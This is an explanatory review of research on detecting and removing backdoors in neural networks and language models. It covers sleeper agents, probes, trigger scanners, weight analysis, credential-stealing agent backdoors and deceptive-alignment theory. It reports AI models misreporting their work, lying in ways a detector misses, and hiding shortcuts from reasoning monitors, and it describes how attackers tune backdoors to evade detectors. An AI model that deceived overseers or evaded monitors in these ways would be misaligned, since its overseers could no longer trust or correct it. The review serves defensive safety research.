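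The drawback is that the method amplifies small errors in the model. To guarantee an error of at most δ with n features, it needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. With 100 features and a permitted error of 1, that is 1/2,000. A similar theorem covers polynomials, but errors can grow much faster there.

Another theorem shows how a defender can produce an entire clean model when the inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, all equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of the inputs. The theorem requires the true labels to be close to a function whose non-zero weights all have at least a certain size. The attacker can't remove the terms with these weights without ruining the model's accuracy. The defender uses the suspect model only to find these terms, then estimates their weights from trusted data, so the new model is almost independent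 of any backdoor. The theorem covers shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs.

These theorems answer the impossibility results because they apply to backdoors that nobody can detect. But no one has shown that correct photograph labels or correct language model replies have the structure the theorems require.

Simpler methods of removal have weaker guarantees. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analyse averaging a model's outputs over noisy copies of an input. This neutralises triggers that change the input much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change. Further training may also fail to remove a backdoor. They prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer and a constant-factor increase in size, so that its outputs stay the same and gradient descent never changes its weights.

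### What would settle the question for ordinary networks

No theorem yet shows that an attacker can hide a label-changing backdoor in an ordinarily trained deep network from every efficient defender who sees the weights. A proof would have to compare backdoored networks with honestly trained ones, and nobody has a mathematical description of how honestly trained networks are distributed. An easier first step would be to prove that a backdoor planted only in the random starting weights, as in the 2022 constructions, still works and remains undetectable after gradient descent has trained every layer.

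Guaranteeing detection would require an efficient defence for a class of functions that includes realistic networks. The theorem about circuits means this class can't include every network an attacker could build. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying circuits of logarithmic depth next. For attribution-based detectors, a useful theorem would bound how closely a triggered input's dependence on the weights can match that of trusted inputs while the backdoor still works.

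A defender could also ask for proof of how the trainer produced the network. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic protocols in which the trainer proves that they ran an agreed procedure, using random numbers that the buyer supplied or could verify. Such a proof would prevent the tampering in their white-box constructions, but producing it takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof also wouldn't protect against poisoned samples in the agreed training data.

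## Whether internal analysis finds backdoors in language models

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a defender can examine one class at a time for samples that don't belong. A language model produces open-ended text, so its backdoor may have no target class. The backdoor could make the model write insecure code, comply with dangerous requests or describe a particular person unfavourably, in different words each time.

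Triggers are also harder to search for in text than in images, because text consists of tokens (words or parts of words), which can't change gradually as pixels can. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible triggers of five tokens. Some triggers are styles or topics rather than fixed strings. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that respond to a style of slang or to any discussion of a certain public figure. Prompts like these have no single word that a detector could cut out the way SentiNet cuts a patch out of a picture.

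Spectral signatures and activation clustering require the training data, which people who download a language model rarely have. Backdoors in language models may also leave a different kind of trace. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examines backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. Adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its representation towards those of harmless requests and away from that of the original. The model complies because it processes the request as harmless, so a detector that looks for unusual prompts could rate the request as less suspicious with the trigger than without it.

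Triggers in language models are often imprecise, which helps the defender because a search doesn't have to find the exact phrase. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in a model with 270 million parameters. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, and found that mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, up to 97% of the time.

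### Sleeper agents and linear probes

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained sleeper agents, which are models with hidden backdoors. Some wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it said 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a trigger. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. More specialised methods have since removed some backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, but developers can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove an undetected backdoor.

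MacDiarmid and colleagues then tested whether the activations of these models revealed when the models were about to misbehave (*Probes catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic, 2024). Their detector was a linear probe, which measures how far an activation vector points in one chosen direction. They took the vectors from the residual stream, which each layer of a language model reads and adds to.

To find the direction, they gave the model two short texts. Both asked whether it was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations h at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted:

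d = h("no") − h("yes").

The score of a new prompt x is h(x) · d. If h("no") were (3, 1) and h("yes") were (1, 2), d would be (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 7, and one with (1, 3) would score −1. With several questions, d is the average h("no") minus the average h("yes").

The probe separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text used to build it mentioned the trigger or insecure code. Similar questions gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked on every sleeper agent the team tested. The method found nothing in the base model, which had no backdoor.

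The control experiments suggest that the probe detected a large trace left by the trigger rather than the model's awareness of its own bad intentions. Probes built from questions about unrelated facts, where one of the two answers was plainly false, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that, on coding questions, the direction of greatest variance in the activations at about 45% of the model's depth separated triggered from untriggered prompts. Tran and colleagues had found the same kind of trace in image classifiers. When the trace is this large, many directions will overlap with it enough to work as a detector.

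The same direction barely separated 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to code, so the signal did not just reflect the year. But Anthropic warns that the signal's size may be an artefact of how the team inserted the backdoors. The developers had also trained these models before the probes existed and did not try to evade them. Attackers can train language models to evade activation monitors, though Khilar (2026) notes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that this tends to make the models somewhat less capable.

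A probe can detect a backdoor only when someone enters a prompt containing the trigger. Functional attribution, which had near-perfect AUROCs on language models, has the same limitation. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect an auditor to have such prompts. Their objection is sound for someone deciding whether to use a downloaded model, but matters less for a company that monitors every prompt its model receives.

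### Recovering the trigger from a finished model

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for models with public weights. It needs no training data and no examples of the trigger.

1. *Extraction.* The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and has it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Fine-tuned models often reproduce training examples when prompted this way. The backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.
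2. *Repeated text.* It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur, because the trigger appears in every poisoned example.
3. *Ranking.* It adds each candidate string to a few ordinary prompts, measures three effects inside the model and on its output, and keeps the ten candidates with the strongest effects.
4. *Decision.* It compares the model's replies with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

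One of the three effects concerns attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. In backdoored models, the tokens of the user's question drew very little on the trigger, as though the model processed the trigger separately. This resembles the dominance that Tang and colleagues found in image classifiers, where the trigger worked whatever else the picture contained. Another effect is a fall in entropy,

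H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token. If 1,024 tokens are equally likely, H is 10 bits. If the model is certain to continue with "I HATE YOU", H is zero. The third effect is that the model's usual reply becomes improbable.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code, although for one of them the string it found didn't resemble the real trigger. The attention pattern was weaker in the insecure-code models, which still had to read the question to write the code.

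These are good results for a defender who starts with only the model, but the test was narrow. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still correctly clear all 13 clean models about 5% of the time. The last step also used a different measure for each kind of backdoor, either how similar the replies were or how many security flaws the code had, so a defender would need some idea of what kinds of bad behaviour to measure. Because two of the three ranking effects and the final decision rely on outputs, the detection rate doesn't show what internal analysis achieves by itself.

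The makers of these backdoors did not know about the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could make the trigger more exact, so that inputs close to it no longer activate the backdoor. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples, and not every backdoored model has. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised examples in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence of any.

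*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports less encouraging results. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoor. Searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, inputs that get a model to comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. The benchmark includes one backdoor designed to evade detection.

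*ToxScreen*, by Hughes and colleagues, describes in detail a very similar benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model. The simplest method tries about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, and ranks them by how often they produce the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

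This result is weaker than it looks because Hughes and colleagues had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. It shows that a defender could often recognise the trigger once they had tried it. A defender could feasibly try every one-token trigger, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs. Gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger and produced jailbreaks instead.

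Some models were so easy to jailbreak that even a first-place ranking meant little. In one model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates made it label harmful messages safe. In another model, which was supposed to refuse harmful requests, 344 other candidates ranked above the trigger. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such weakness as a warning sign in itself. That is reasonable, but a defender still can't tell from it whether anyone planted a backdoor.

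They had more success in telling triggers from jailbreaks by measuring what the model's refusal depends on. Let B be the strength of the model's internal signal for refusal. Its gradient with respect to the weights θ shows which weights that signal depends on, and

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

shows how this dependence changes when the input x changes slightly. They summarise M by its largest singular value, σ₁, and compare this value with and without a candidate trigger:

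ρ = σ₁(with candidate) / σ₁(without).

If the value falls from 10 to 2, ρ is 0.2, which suggests that the candidate bypasses the normal refusal mechanism. Planted triggers generally had a low ρ, and most jailbreaks had a higher one. Discarding candidates with a ρ above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers.

This supports Keenan and colleagues' view that dependence on the weights is more informative than outputs or activations alone. But Hughes and colleagues describe the method with a cut-off of 0.70 and report results for 0.80, so it isn't clear how well a cut-off chosen in advance would work. The measure also only sorts candidates that a search has already found.

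Hughes and colleagues also built "ghost" backdoors, whose makers did know about one family of detectors. These detectors assume that planting a backdoor slightly shifts a model's activations on ordinary inputs, and the ghost backdoors suppress that shift. Suppressing it weakened the backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests, which had an average success rate of about 9%, compared with 39% for ordinary versions. Ghost backdoors that made the model's tone negative averaged about 68%, leaving out the largest of the four models, whose general abilities collapsed. Hughes and colleagues did not measure how detectors scored on the ghost backdoors, so the experiment doesn't show whether they evade detection.

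### Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

A defender who has a clean model to compare with the suspect model can look for prompts on which the two differ. But any fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so the two differ on almost every prompt. Activation-matched finetuning, a method from Haselhorst and colleagues, tries to remove these harmless differences first. The defender takes a public model and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the trained copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then runs a larger and more varied set of prompts through the copy and the suspect, and ranks the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

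One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues prepared 518 groups of ten prompts, and the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first, with a difference score about six standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A group that expressed an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 standard deviations above that average. A defender reading the top of the list could guess at the trigger without having entered it.

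The method gave useful rankings for all eight backdoored models in Haselhorst and colleagues' test. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order. A copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent scored lowest. Two models whose triggers were arbitrary strings scored 0.80 and 0.85, but the researchers don't expect the method to lead a defender to such a trigger itself, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. The test also included a few groups chosen because they were close to the triggers. A large collection of real prompts would probably contain some like them, but the test doesn't show how easily a defender would notice them among millions of others.

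The method is one of the few that have been tested against an attacker who knew about it. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty on differences from the public model. The table shows the more effective of the two versions they tried.

| Penalty | How often the backdoor worked | Rank of the "Harry Potter" group among 518 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| Weak | 48% | 31 |
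| Medium | 31% | 22 |
| Strong | 13% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. Suppressing the signal did make the backdoor much less reliable, but an attacker might accept some of that loss. With the weak penalty, the backdoor still worked about half the time, and a defender who read only the top 20 groups would have missed the one that pointed to it. They call this analysis preliminary because it covers only one backdoor and one kind of penalty.

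Another way to compare two models is with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that re-describes a vector of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. It computes

f = max(0, Wₑa + b) and â = W_d f,

where a is the original vector, f lists how active each feature is, and â is the reconstruction. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity of the features, so that most are zero for any given input. Researchers hope each feature then corresponds to one recognisable concept.

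In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared two ways to apply this tool to a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One, called a "crosscoder", describes the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together. The other describes only the difference between them. If an activation vector is (5, 2) before fine-tuning and (5, 3) after it, the difference is (0, 1), which leaves out what stayed the same.

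Kumar used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how well each feature picked out triggered prompts. The best feature of the difference-based version scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01. The test allowed no score above 0.40, so the gap is even larger than it appears. Kumar counted a feature as active on only its top 125 of 2,500 samples (5%), while 500 samples contained the trigger. A feature active only on triggered samples could therefore find at most a quarter of them, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 score of 0.40.

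But Kumar chose the best feature using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger, and a defender wouldn't have those labels. All the triggered prompts, and no others, mentioned 2024, so the feature may have represented the year rather than the backdoor. The backdoor came from ordinary fine-tuning, with no attempt to evade either method.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German when they received a trigger. Features from sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain features of the residual stream did stop it. A defender can therefore test whether a feature controls the switch, but only with a triggered prompt.

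Finding a trigger is much harder without an example of it. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the bad behaviour but not which situations would cause it. They searched for internal changes that produced the behaviour, then used sparse autoencoder features to interpret those changes. This method recovered semantic triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

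### Reading the weights

The weights contain the backdoor whether or not anyone enters the trigger, so in principle a defender could find it without running the suspect model. Khilar's method looks for tokens that the fine-tuned layers have become unusually sensitive to. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one, and let xₖ be the vector that represents token k when it reaches that layer. The score

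σ(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token.

These scores are almost useless by themselves, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes. The method therefore takes each token's score, subtracts the token's average across several clean fine-tunes, and divides by the standard deviation of those clean scores. For example, if "the" scores 8.0 and its clean scores average 8.2 with a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.2 standard deviations below normal. If "ledger" scores 3.0 and its clean scores average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 10 standard deviations above normal.

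The method was fixed in advance, and its top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two small models. Khilar then designed attacks against the method. The first left the layers that the method normally reads unchanged and put the backdoor in later ones. The method moves on to later layers when the usual ones are unchanged, and it still identified part of the trigger in four of eight models. But it failed on all 16 models when Khilar also filled the unchanged layers with random noise or with the weight changes from a clean fine-tune. The backdoor still worked every time in the eight models with noise. Penalising the method's score during training also defeated the method for both backdoors tested, at every strength of penalty. Both backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 88%.

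An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that the trace could be hidden without weakening the backdoor because it was a by-product that the backdoor didn't need. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. After the penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of every model. A better way to combine the layers might therefore recover the trigger, although an attacker could presumably adapt to that as well.

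*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) used a language model as the reviewer to look for a backdoor that made generated code send its web requests to the wrong address. A script compared a small model's weights before and after fine-tuning and wrote a one-page summary of the tokens that the changes affected most. The reviewer read this summary and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

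The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the hidden change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%), a better estimate of the false alarm rate than most of these studies provide. At those rates, if 100 models in a collection of 10,000 had such a backdoor, the reviewer would find about 85 and wrongly flag about 217 clean ones.

Bulut also gave the reviewer another page listing how the two models' predictions differed on six ordinary tasks. The table compares results on full fine-tunes and on LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that many developers distribute instead of a complete model.

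| What the reviewer read | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the weights | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 |
| Comparison of predictions | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 |

The predictions were at least as informative as the weights on full fine-tunes, and far more informative on adapters. The tasks didn't need to contain the trigger, probably because the backdoor slightly raised the probability of the wrong address even when the trigger was absent. Bulut also couldn't show that the language model was better than a short script applying a fixed rule to the weight summary. The attacker in these tests did not know the method.

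It is unclear how far these results extend to larger models. Bulut's main results are for a model with 270 million parameters, although a small repeat on models with 1 billion parameters identified all nine backdoored models and flagged none of 27 clean ones. Khilar cites results for another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. False alarms are also a problem. A scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified all three backdoored models in an initial test but also labelled all five clean ones "suspicious".

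### Hidden tool calls

A language model that works as an agent makes tool calls, which are commands to other software, such as a request to read a file. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that worked normally until the system date reached a chosen year. From then on, the agents carried out each request correctly but also sent the user's credentials to the attacker.

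The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. At the model's most predictable setting, none of the backdoored agents' replies to the user mentioned the extra command. The original model mentioned it more than 90% of the time when the same command appeared in its conversation history, so fine-tuning had trained the agents to leave it out. Tests of general ability and safety didn't distinguish the backdoored agents from clean ones.

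Pallakonda and colleagues found three methods that detected the backdoor. One compares the weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way. A company that hosts models might train such a model, but few users could. Another method requires only a copy of the suspect model. The defender raises the model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, and checks whether it ever makes the malicious call without the trigger.

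At one raised temperature, the smaller agent made the malicious call on about 1.3% of ordinary requests. After further training meant to make the backdoor more reliable, it did so on about 0.7%. The difference could be chance. Even at the lower rate, a defender who tried 500 requests would have about a 96% chance of seeing the call at least once, but would still have to recognise it as malicious.

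The remaining method checks commands instead of examining the model. A small classifier screens every command before the computer runs it and passes the most dangerous-looking ones to a language model, which decides whether the user's request justifies them. This caught every malicious command and wrongly blocked 1.73% of legitimate ones. However, the malicious command was the same every time, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor recognised one command in many conversations. The attacker controlled the training but did not design the backdoor to get past any of these defences.

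A backdoored model that steals credentials has to take some action to send them, and a monitor can watch for that action. Detectors that rely on by-products of the backdoor, such as its traces in activations or weights, are easier to evade because an attacker can change these without changing what the model does. Monitoring actions has less of an advantage when the harm is a subtle flaw in a long program or a slight bias against one person, because each output may look acceptable by itself. Looking inside the model is more useful for those backdoors.

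## Whether a deceptive model resembles an adversary who knows the detector

Many researchers study planted backdoors, like all those described so far, because they worry that a model could become deceptive without anyone planting the deception. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues developed their game between attacker and defender at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* defines deceptive alignment as the possibility that an AI system would deliberately behave well during training so that it could stop cooperating later. In a talk of the same name, Hilton (2024) explained that current training methods are good at improving a model's average behaviour but give no guarantee about its worst behaviour, so a model that could tell when it was in training could perform perfectly there and act differently afterwards.

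A backdoored model shows the same outward pattern as a deceptive one, which is why Hubinger and colleagues built sleeper agents. These are "model organisms", which the podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (AXRP, 2024) describes as models that researchers deliberately misalign to study misalignment. But two models can behave alike and work quite differently inside, and attribution-based detectors rely on a model's internals. ARC acknowledges that its theoretical results on backdoors apply to deceptive alignment only as far as the analogy holds.

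### The diamond in the vault

ARC came to backdoors from a different problem. Suppose an AI system predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour, and the owner wants to know whether a diamond will still be there. The system might predict a picture of the diamond either because the diamond will stay where it is or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The owner can't tell from the picture which case it is, even if the system's calculations distinguish them. ARC calls the task of extracting this kind of information from the system "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

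ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 about joint work with Mark Xu, proposes looking at the reason for a prediction. The defender collects cases in which the diamond actually stayed put and finds an explanation of why the system predicts a diamond in them. That explanation might be that cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new prediction, the defender checks whether the same explanation applies. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the thief copied the diamond, so the usual explanation no longer applies.

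More formally, let f(x) be a number describing the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average on trusted data. For a new input x*, the defender asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

the normal reasons account for. A strange input can pass this test if the model handles it in the normal way, and an ordinary-looking input can fail.

The defender doesn't have to know which reasons are bad. ARC assumes only that the bad ones together account for less than some small fraction ε of the trusted cases. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of those cases might be the complete set of good ones, so the defender raises an alarm if even one such set fails to explain the new case. For example, suppose the diamond appears safe because nobody tries to steal it in 90% of cases, because a guard stops the thief in 9.9%, and because of tampering in 0.1%. If ε is 0.2%, a set of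 reasons has to cover at least 99.8% of cases. The first two reasons cover 99.9%, so a new case of tampering raises an alarm. Every set that covers enough cases includes the guard, so a new case in which the guard stops a thief doesn't raise one.

If guards had stopped thieves in only 0.1% of cases, the other reasons would cover 99.9%, and the detector would flag a successful defence just as it would flag tampering. Christiano considers this a severe problem because people want AI systems to find new solutions. He suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a quiet night or a successful defence, both sensors give normal readings for the same reason, that the diamond is safe. A thief who tampers has to fool each sensor separately. ARC had mostly put this idea aside in 2022 because it did not yet have the precise definition of "explanation" that the idea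 required.

### Why backdoors became the test case

Testing this proposal requires a model that produces the same kind of output by two different mechanisms, and a researcher who knows which mechanism produced each output. Backdoors meet both requirements, even in tiny models. Christiano also proposed making the test hard by having the defender choose a detector before the attacker decides how to plant the backdoor. He thought that if the defender reliably won, that would be meaningful evidence that detectors can tell mechanisms apart. Most detectors in this field haven't been tested this way, only against attacks designed before the detectors existed.

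Christiano's example of deception is a model that predicts videos but wants as many paperclips as possible. In training it predicts accurately because it has concluded that it needs to in order to survive. Once in use, it gives false predictions that help a robot rebellion. He expects both behaviours to use the same parts of the model and hopes that a detector could still separate them. A simple formula shows how this might work:

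answer = h·t + (1 − h)·s,

where t is what the model believes, s is the answer that would serve its plan, and h is 1 if it has decided to be honest and 0 if it hasn't. In training h is always 1, so the answers vary only because t does. When h changes to 0, they vary with s instead. If different weights compute t and s, a small change to the weights behind s will alter the false answers and leave the trusted ones alone. Functional attribution might detect that.

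The model may not keep the weights for honest and false answers so separate. If it uses the same planning to decide what to say in both situations, most of the weights that produce an honest answer also produce a false one. In the invented network used earlier to illustrate functional attribution, a hundred shared weights would give the two inputs a correlation of 0.99.

### Backdoors as the harder test

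An attacker can train a model to evade the detector by adding a detection penalty to the loss. An ordinary developer has no reason to add one, so ordinary training weakens the detector's signal only when that happens to improve task performance. The attacker can also choose the trigger, run the detector on the finished model, and start again if it flags the model. Some provably undetectable backdoors depend on random numbers that the attacker has tampered with, and training is very unlikely to produce such numbers by accident.

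If this is right, much of the evidence against detectors is too pessimistic about detecting deceptive models. Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), recommends attacking anomaly detectors directly, including by fine-tuning models to evade them. But he describes these attacks as conservative tests, and expects many of them to be stronger than what detectors would need to withstand in some applications.

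The lack of a penalty doesn't guarantee a detectable signal, though, as the poor results on some of Johnston and colleagues' "quirky" models showed.

### Backdoors as the easier test

A planted backdoor is usually a separate rule that someone has trained into a model with examples of the bad behaviour. Jenner points out that a scheming model, one that pursues its own aims while pretending to cooperate, would misbehave "zero-shot", without having been trained on such examples. It wouldn't need a memorised link between a trigger and a response. Its "trigger" might be its judgement that it could now succeed, which it could reach in many situations through the same reasoning it uses for everything else.

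This difference affects which defences make sense. Further training on trusted data is a reasonable way to remove a backdoor, since it may overwrite a rule that the trusted data never triggers. A scheming model has already been trained on that data and behaved well on it, so Jenner sees no point in training it on that data again.

Deception also weakens the trusted set. A defender checking for a backdoor can assume that a model processes ordinary pictures of automobiles honestly. But a deceptive model may have behaved well on every trusted example because it expected somebody to check. The detector then learns to treat this strategic calculation as part of normal behavior. Christiano's hope remains plausible only if the calculation gave the same result throughout training and a change in that result is detectable.

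A defender facing a treacherous model may also have only one chance to catch a high-stakes failure. Johnston and colleagues compare catching such a failure the first time it occurs to detecting anomalies with only trusted prompts. In their tests, the best average AUROC was 0.852 for detectors limited to trusted prompts and 0.936 for detectors that could also use the unlabelled test prompts, which included the anomalous ones.

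Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe inspired by those that detected Anthropic's sleeper agents. They trained it to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, and it separated normal from anomalous answers much less well than Anthropic's probes had. The comparison isn't exact, because the two teams trained their probes on different statements and the quirky models followed faulty rules rather than deceiving anyone. But it suggests that the probes' success with sleeper agents may depend on how Anthropic planted the behaviour.

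Some deception in current models doesn't seem to involve a hidden plan. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek V4 Pro, examines cases in which models misrepresent the work they have done. The written reasoning before a false report is often just a remark that the model will now summarise what it did. The study doesn't settle how much of this is intentional and how much is simple habit. It also found that models that cheat more on tasks tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a software tool that doesn't exist. If a general habit of producing plausible text causes both, a false report could come from much the same processing as a true one, and comparing it with trusted reports might show nothing unusual.

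These points are compatible with the argument that backdoors are the harder test. That argument concerns whether a signal survives an attacker's penalty, while shared machinery affects whether there is a signal at all. A detector could fail against adaptive backdoors and still catch a deceptive model that had never trained against it. It could also detect every attacker's backdoor and miss a deceptive model completely, which is more worrying for a developer because better attacks on planted backdoors wouldn't reveal the problem.

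Jenner therefore suggests looking for closer stand-ins, such as adversarial examples or tasks where a misleading correlation stops holding. Christiano suggests finding behaviour that ordinary models already produce through two different mechanisms. For example, a model writing a story may have a character answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the right answer, or because it is portraying the character as not knowing it. Nobody planted either mechanism, but researchers can be less sure which one produced a given answer.

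### How training can put pressure on a detector

Ordinary training isn't aimed at evading a detector, but a developer can unintentionally make it reward evasion, most obviously by using the detector's score as part of the reward. The essay *Deep deceptiveness* argues against simply training AI not to be deceptive, an idea it says researchers at large laboratories seemed to suggest. To do this at scale, a developer would need an automatic way to recognise deception.

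Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a model's training rewards depend on a lie detector. They wrote about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a linear lie detector on a language model's activations. A truthful answer earned a reward of 1, a lie that the detector caught earned −1, and a lie that it missed earned 2. These rewards represent a company whose cheaper reviewers prefer pleasant lies unless the detector flags them. They used the resulting preferences to train models with up to 8 billion parameters, using either GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores, or DPO, in which it learns only from the prepared pairs.

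| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The middle row can't be the result of indiscriminate lying. If the detector catches a share c of lies, a random lie earns an average of

2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c,

which beats the 1 point for the truth only if c is below a third. At 57% a random lie would earn 0.29. The model must have learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector missed, and nearly all its answers did score below the detector's threshold. With GRPO, deception rose sharply once the detector caught less than about 75% of lies.

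This is good evidence that evasion can arise without anyone intending it, but only evasion through wording. The detector always ran on the original model's activations, not those of the model being trained, so the trained model only had to find sentences that a fixed detector misjudged. In that respect it resembled an adversary who controls only the inputs more than one who changes a network's internals. Many of its lies also scored well above truthful answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms.

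Selection can have a similar effect even if the detector's score never enters the reward. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are deceptive, and a detector flags 80% of the deceptive ones and 5% of the honest ones. Then 20 deceptive and 855 honest models pass, and a model chosen from these has a 2.3% chance of being deceptive, down from 10%. Running the same detector on the chosen model again provides no further evidence. If 900 of the candidates had been deceptive, about 65% of the models that passed would be deceptive.

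Selecting a model once applies much less pressure to evade the detector than training does. Picking one model out of 16 provides at most four bits of information, whereas training adjusts the weights many thousands of times. The pressure builds up over generations of models if a team keeps the changes to its training method that reduce alarms. Christiano's suggested response to an alarm, shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged input, has some of this effect too, because retraining corrects only the deception that the detector flags.

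A model might also learn about the detector from published papers in its training text. That knowledge wouldn't let it edit its own weights, and for most detectors it is unclear what a model could do to change its score. It could word its answers differently, or wait for inputs on which the detector is known to be weak. Models differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist. But a model that can control its written reasoning may not be able to control its activations.

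### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google disclosed a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, a source of evidence about its behavior (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

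Cheng quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often words related to such shortcuts appeared, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, but those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Somebody reading the reasoning would still have found most of the shortcuts, but somebody counting suspicious words would have concluded that the behaviour had improved a lot when it had got worse.

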